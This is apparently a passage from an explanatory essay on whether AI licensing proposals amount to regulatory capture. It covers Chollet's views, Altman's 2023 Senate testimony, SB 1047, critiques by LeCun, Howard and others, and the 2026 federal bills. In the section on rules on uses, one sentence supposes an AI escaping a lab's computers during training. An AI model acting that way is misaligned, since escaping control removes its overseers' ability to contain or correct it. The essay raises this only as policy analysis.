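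He has also described harm caused by beliefs about AI. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, written while he was at Google, reports that he had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years. Others had stopped because they expected AGI to make everyone rich. He compared both groups to cults and wrote that a takeover by Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, was not worth worrying about. One reason he gave was that AI still lacked intelligence and generality, a claim that is harder to defend after the ARC-AGI scores of 2026.

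The dangers he does accept come from how people use AI, such as a government spying on its citizens or a company trying to get more clicks. Engagement fits this description less neatly, because software told to maximize it can spread false stories without being asked to, simply because they serve that goal. When Fridman asked how hard it would be to build human values into such systems, Chollet said the task was to design the right objective, and that this would become a growing concern. People who fear a runaway AI worry about a similar mistake in a far more capable system, but in Chollet's example a company chose the goal and could quickly replace it.

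## Does he see licensing as regulatory capture, and is the charge sound?

Chollet has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover more than once, but he is not known to have accused the leading labs of promoting it to win rules that protect them. Other advocates of open AI made that accusation in 2023. It needs testing because one of the bills before Congress in December 2026 would create a form of licensing.

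When Fridman asked him in 2019 about long-term existential threats, Chollet declined to make predictions because he doubted that anyone could foresee the dangers of the next 50 or 100 years. He said people already faced "concrete and present dangers" from news feeds and biased algorithms. He also saw a risk in a company or a government controlling such algorithms. Someone with those worries might dislike a licensing agency, because it gives a government power over who builds AI, but might equally dislike leaving companies unregulated.

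His later comparison of AI doomsayers to cults doesn't fit the capture charge well, because cult members believe their prophecy and a company can pursue capture without believing it, as long as legislators do. Some people could be sincere while others exploit their sincerity, but Chollet has publicly discussed only the sincere ones. His harshest criticism of a lab, in the Patel interview, was about OpenAI's secrecy and the money it drew towards language models, neither of which involved help from a regulator.

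He also has no known comment on the March 2023 open letter that asked labs to pause their largest training runs for six months, Sam Altman's Senate testimony that May, or SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. He is not among the 228 signatories of the *Open Letter* that asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, but this is weak evidence of his position, since most of the bill's opponents didn't sign either. He was still at Google, which may have kept him from signing, though at least one Google engineer did sign.

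Knoop's name is fifth on the list. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches V3 interactive benchmark and $10K agent contest* (2025), he thought the bill relied on predictions of harm that the ARC results had shown to be premature. He objected in particular to the assumption that AGI would come from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a vast body of text. He preferred to wait for evidence, and argued that society responds well to harms that are fast and visible. In the No Priors podcast episode *How the ARC Prize is democratizing the race to AGI*, he had also discussed the danger of regulating AGI too early.

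Knoop's objection is about timing and doesn't involve capture. It also fits SB 1047 poorly, because the bill targeted mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more, and a model could help somebody cause either without being AGI.

### Altman's request for licences

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke the licences. He asked senators not to shut out smaller companies or open-source projects. A few days later he and two co-authors put the exemption in writing, saying that models "below a significant capability threshold" would need no licence or audit (quoted in Bryson, 2023, *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*).

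Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, saw the exemption as the real purpose. She thought Altman wanted governments to help OpenAI and its backers keep their hold on the market while ordinary AI software escaped the rules that apply to other products. Unlike most people who accused OpenAI of capture, she feared it would bring too little regulation rather than too much.

That same month, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, proposed a broader system that would require licences for some applications, powerful models and the data centres that run them. The newsletter *AI #14* considered this a more plausible attempt at a "ladder pull" than Altman's plan, meaning an attempt by an established company to stop others from following it. Microsoft rents out computing power, so a licence for data centres could also burden its smaller competitors in that business.

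### How a licence could protect a large lab

The capture argument has five steps:

1. A leading lab warns that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. It asks the government to license developers.
3. A licence requires safety tests, secure facilities, lawyers and reports, and much of this costs the same whatever the size of the applicant.
4. The lab can afford these costs and a small developer can't. A developer that releases its weights has a further problem, because it can't promise to control what strangers do with them.
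5. Competitors give up or never start, and the lab keeps its customers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs $5 million. That adds 5% to the costs of a lab that spends $100 million on training, but doubles the costs of a developer that spends $5 million. If each expects its model to earn 20% more than it cost to train, the large lab's expected profit falls from $20 million to $15 million. The small developer's goes from a $1 million profit to a $4 million loss, so it doesn't build the model.

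The result depends on the third step. If compliance instead cost 5% of each training budget, the small developer would pay $250,000, and both firms would keep three-quarters of their profit. Real rules fall somewhere in between, because a larger model may take longer to test, but every applicant has to learn the law and hire someone to deal with the agency.

In a 29 October 2023 post reproduced by DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He told others who had warned about AI, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that they were "giving ammunition" to lobbyists who wanted to ban open research. He said that if the lobbying worked, a few companies would control AI (Tech Newsday, *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering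 could do more harm than good*, 2023).

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, made a more careful version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was answering a white paper that proposed standards for developing and deploying powerful models, and ways to enforce them. Howard argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. The only way to comply, he argued, is to withhold the model itself and sell people a restricted service. Those who still have full access, mainly large companies and governments, then gain power over everyone else.

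LeCun's version of the charge depends on what Altman, Hassabis and Amodei intended, and the only evidence in his post is that they were lobbying. Howard's version would hold even if every lab leader were sincere, and readers can check it against the text of a bill.

### SB 1047 as a test

SB 1047 was not a licensing bill, because developers would not have needed permission to train or release a model. They would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report serious incidents and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. These duties would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or to expensive adaptations of such models.

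With that threshold, the small developer in the example pays nothing and a lab just above the line pays 5%, so the rule puts the larger firm at a disadvantage. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. After winning amendments, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Several signatories of the veto letter nevertheless alleged capture. Shivani Mitra, chief executive of the open-model company Nous Research, blamed "powerful monopolies". Yet the other signatories included employees of Meta, Nvidia and IBM, partners at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI. Their opposition suggests that SB 1047 wasn't a plot by big technology companies. OpenAI might still have wanted a different law that suited it better, so its opposition to this bill doesn't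 rule out that it sought capture elsewhere.

The critics had a better argument about open weights. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* warned that a jury would decide what "reasonable" care meant, and only once a case came to trial, so few developers, if any, would risk releasing an open model. Siddhartha Jain, an Nvidia researcher who signed the veto letter, pointed out that the open-source community relies on models that large organisations have already trained.

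In the example, this might hurt a small developer that the bill exempts. Suppose the large lab expects $3 million in goodwill and outside improvements from releasing its weights. It also sees a 1% chance that someone will misuse them and a court will order it to pay $500 million. The expected cost of release is $5 million, so the lab keeps the weights private. The small developer has no compliance costs, but it can't adapt a $100 million model that it could otherwise have used for free.

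That is a real drawback, and a threshold doesn't remove it. But it is an unusual kind of capture, because the company with the most to lose in 2024 was Meta, which gave away the weights of its Llama models and was far richer than OpenAI or Anthropic. The bill might have helped closed labs against an open competitor, but it wasn't a case of large companies shutting out small ones.

Bengio accepted that the bill might affect open-source development at the frontier. He wrote that he had always supported open source but didn't see it as "an end in itself". In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers*, Bengio (2024) compared the bill to the safety rules for cars, electrical appliances and buildings. The comparison supports having some rules, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should answer for what others do with its product. That kind of responsibility is less common in those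 industries.

Another objection contradicts the capture charge. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* complained that a cost threshold penalises whoever invests first. Because computing gets cheaper, a competitor might train a similar model six months later for less than the threshold and escape regulation. If so, the bill would have helped followers catch up with the leaders. The letter, which addressed an earlier draft, also warned that officials would inspect exempt companies' accounts to confirm that they qualified, and that smaller firms would bear the cost of these inspections.

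Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He thought a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This is a difficulty for anyone trying to prevent capture, because a high threshold spares small developers but also lets through any cheap model that turns out to be dangerous. Newsom also wrote that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, a phrase the AI researcher Andrew Ng quoted with approval in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

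### Profit and danger

Suppose a company that makes fire doors lobbies for a law requiring them in hotels. It will profit from the law and may exaggerate the danger, but hotels do catch fire. To judge whether the law is worthwhile, we would look at fire records and tests of the doors, not at the company's profits. Those profits are still a reason to check its evidence more carefully and to look for clauses that only its own doors satisfy.

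Such laws attract alliances that economists call "Baptists and bootleggers." In 1983 Bruce Yandle described how both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans sent them customers. In his post, LeCun cast Hinton and Bengio as the Baptists and the lab leaders as the bootleggers. But Hinton and Bengio's arguments could be right even if the labs profit from regulation, and Bengio, an academic, had no frontier model to protect.

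The same suspicion applies to opponents of regulation. Meta benefited from being free to release Llama, and investors benefit when the startups they own have lower costs. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, noted that challengers to the big companies were also asking governments to step in. Rejecting every argument that came with a financial interest would exclude most of the arguments on both sides.

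Chollet's technical views could make the charge of regulatory capture more attractive. Anyone who thinks runaway AI is a distant prospect will want to know why companies keep warning about it, and self-interest is an easy explanation. Another is that the companies are sincere but mistaken, and his remark about cults is closer to that. But neither explanation is evidence that runaway AI is distant. That depends on what AI systems can do, and Chollet's own tests are better evidence of that than anyone's motives.

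### Rules on uses

Most of these critics wanted to regulate how people use AI, not how models are built. Such a law might require a hospital to test a diagnostic program, or punish someone who clones a voice to commit fraud. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), from Howard's lab Answer.AI, recommended holding people accountable for harmful use, increasing transparency, and adding technical expertise in government. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor who signed the veto letter, also told Newsom to regulate "use cases". IBM had made a similar case at Altman's Senate hearing.

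This approach has clear advantages. A hospital knows its patients and can judge how much harm an error would do, while the developer of a general model can't foresee every use. A small lab doesn't need a licence to experiment. Existing agencies can do much of the regulating, and the rules cover cheap models as well as expensive ones.

Regulating uses suits the harms Chollet has stressed. A law could require platforms to let users choose the goal of their feed, or forbid police to track people by their faces, without limiting who may train a model. He has not said whether he would rather regulate uses or models.

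The main weakness of regulating applications is that punishment comes after the harm. John Twigg, who also signed the veto letter, wanted California to regulate applications such as "bio terror, fraud" and leave the tools alone. Punishing people afterwards works tolerably well for fraud, because most frauds are small, victims can sometimes recover their money and the threat of prison deters some offenders. But murder by pathogen is already illegal, and punishment can't undo an epidemic. An attacker who is willing to die, or who expects never to be caught, may not care about the penalty.

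Some rules on uses do act earlier. A government can require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and refuse dangerous sequences. This blocks one route to a pathogen, whichever AI model the attacker consulted. Screening doesn't help if the AI itself causes the harm, for instance by escaping from a lab's computers during training, because no user has broken a rule. Only a duty on the developer applies then. How much that matters depends on how likely such an event is, which is the disagreement the capture charge was supposed to avoid.

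### The proposals of 2026

The dispute centred on open weights again in 2026. In June, Lambert and Xu warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that federal action might restrict or ban open source, perhaps by accident. That summer Microsoft, which had proposed licences for powerful models three years earlier, joined Nvidia and more than 250 other organisations in signing a letter defending open-weight models. The signatories asked for targeted measures against genuine risks, according to Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026).

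OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people noticed their absence, and Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei then published the company's position. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* that he opposed a ban on open weights but wanted mandatory safety testing, export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers, often a competitor's. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, retorted that the company merely wanted to ban everything that made open-weight models good. He noted that Anthropic had never released one.

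The capture charge is stronger here than it was against SB 1047, because Anthropic, a closed lab, was asking for rules that would burden its open competitors. A crackdown on distillation would directly protect Anthropic's investment, but a safety test would apply to its own models too, and whether the test favoured the company would depend on details such as who paid for it and what an open developer had to promise.

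Those details can be changed. Slater argues that safety bills often assume that one company builds a product, distributes it and controls what happens afterwards. In recent California debates, open-source developers pointed out where that assumption failed, and legislators amended the rules without giving up their safety goals. But somebody has to read the drafts and take part in the debates, and Slater worries that the open-source community lacks the people to do it.

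By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI. The news site Transformer (December 2026) reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the labs would not get the single set of national rules that OpenAI asked for in 2024.

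| Proposal | Main provision | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Small, unless the regulator often blocks models |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before release of an advanced model | Delay, which hurts newcomers most |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Liability could deter open release; growth limits could hold back the leaders |

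The MONITOR Act is the closest to what Altman proposed in 2023, and the only one of the three built around licensing. Its effect on small developers depends on how it defines an advanced model. An earlier federal bill discussed in *AI #179 Part 2* applied its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending. One early analysis found that the earlier bill wouldn't end open source, but that the regulator could move the thresholds. That worry is reasonable, because a company that couldn't get Congress to set a low threshold might later get an agency to do it with less publicity.

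Even with a high threshold, waiting for approval would hurt newcomers more than established labs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that approval takes six months. An established lab can keep selling its previous model while it waits. A newcomer has no previous model to sell, and if it spends $10 million a month on staff and computers, the wait costs it $60 million. An exemption for small models wouldn't help, because a newcomer needs an advanced model to challenge the leaders. A legal deadline for the regulator's decision would reduce the established lab's advantage, although a rushed regulator might approve a model it shouldn't.

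Open developers would probably face a harder examination as well. Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, a careful regulator would ask for stronger evidence before approving their release. Closed labs would benefit from that higher standard, but the greater risk would still justify it.

Chollet has made no known comment on any of the three proposals. All three provide for government evaluations. The ARC Prize Foundation requested such evaluations in 2025 but did not ask for a power to block models.
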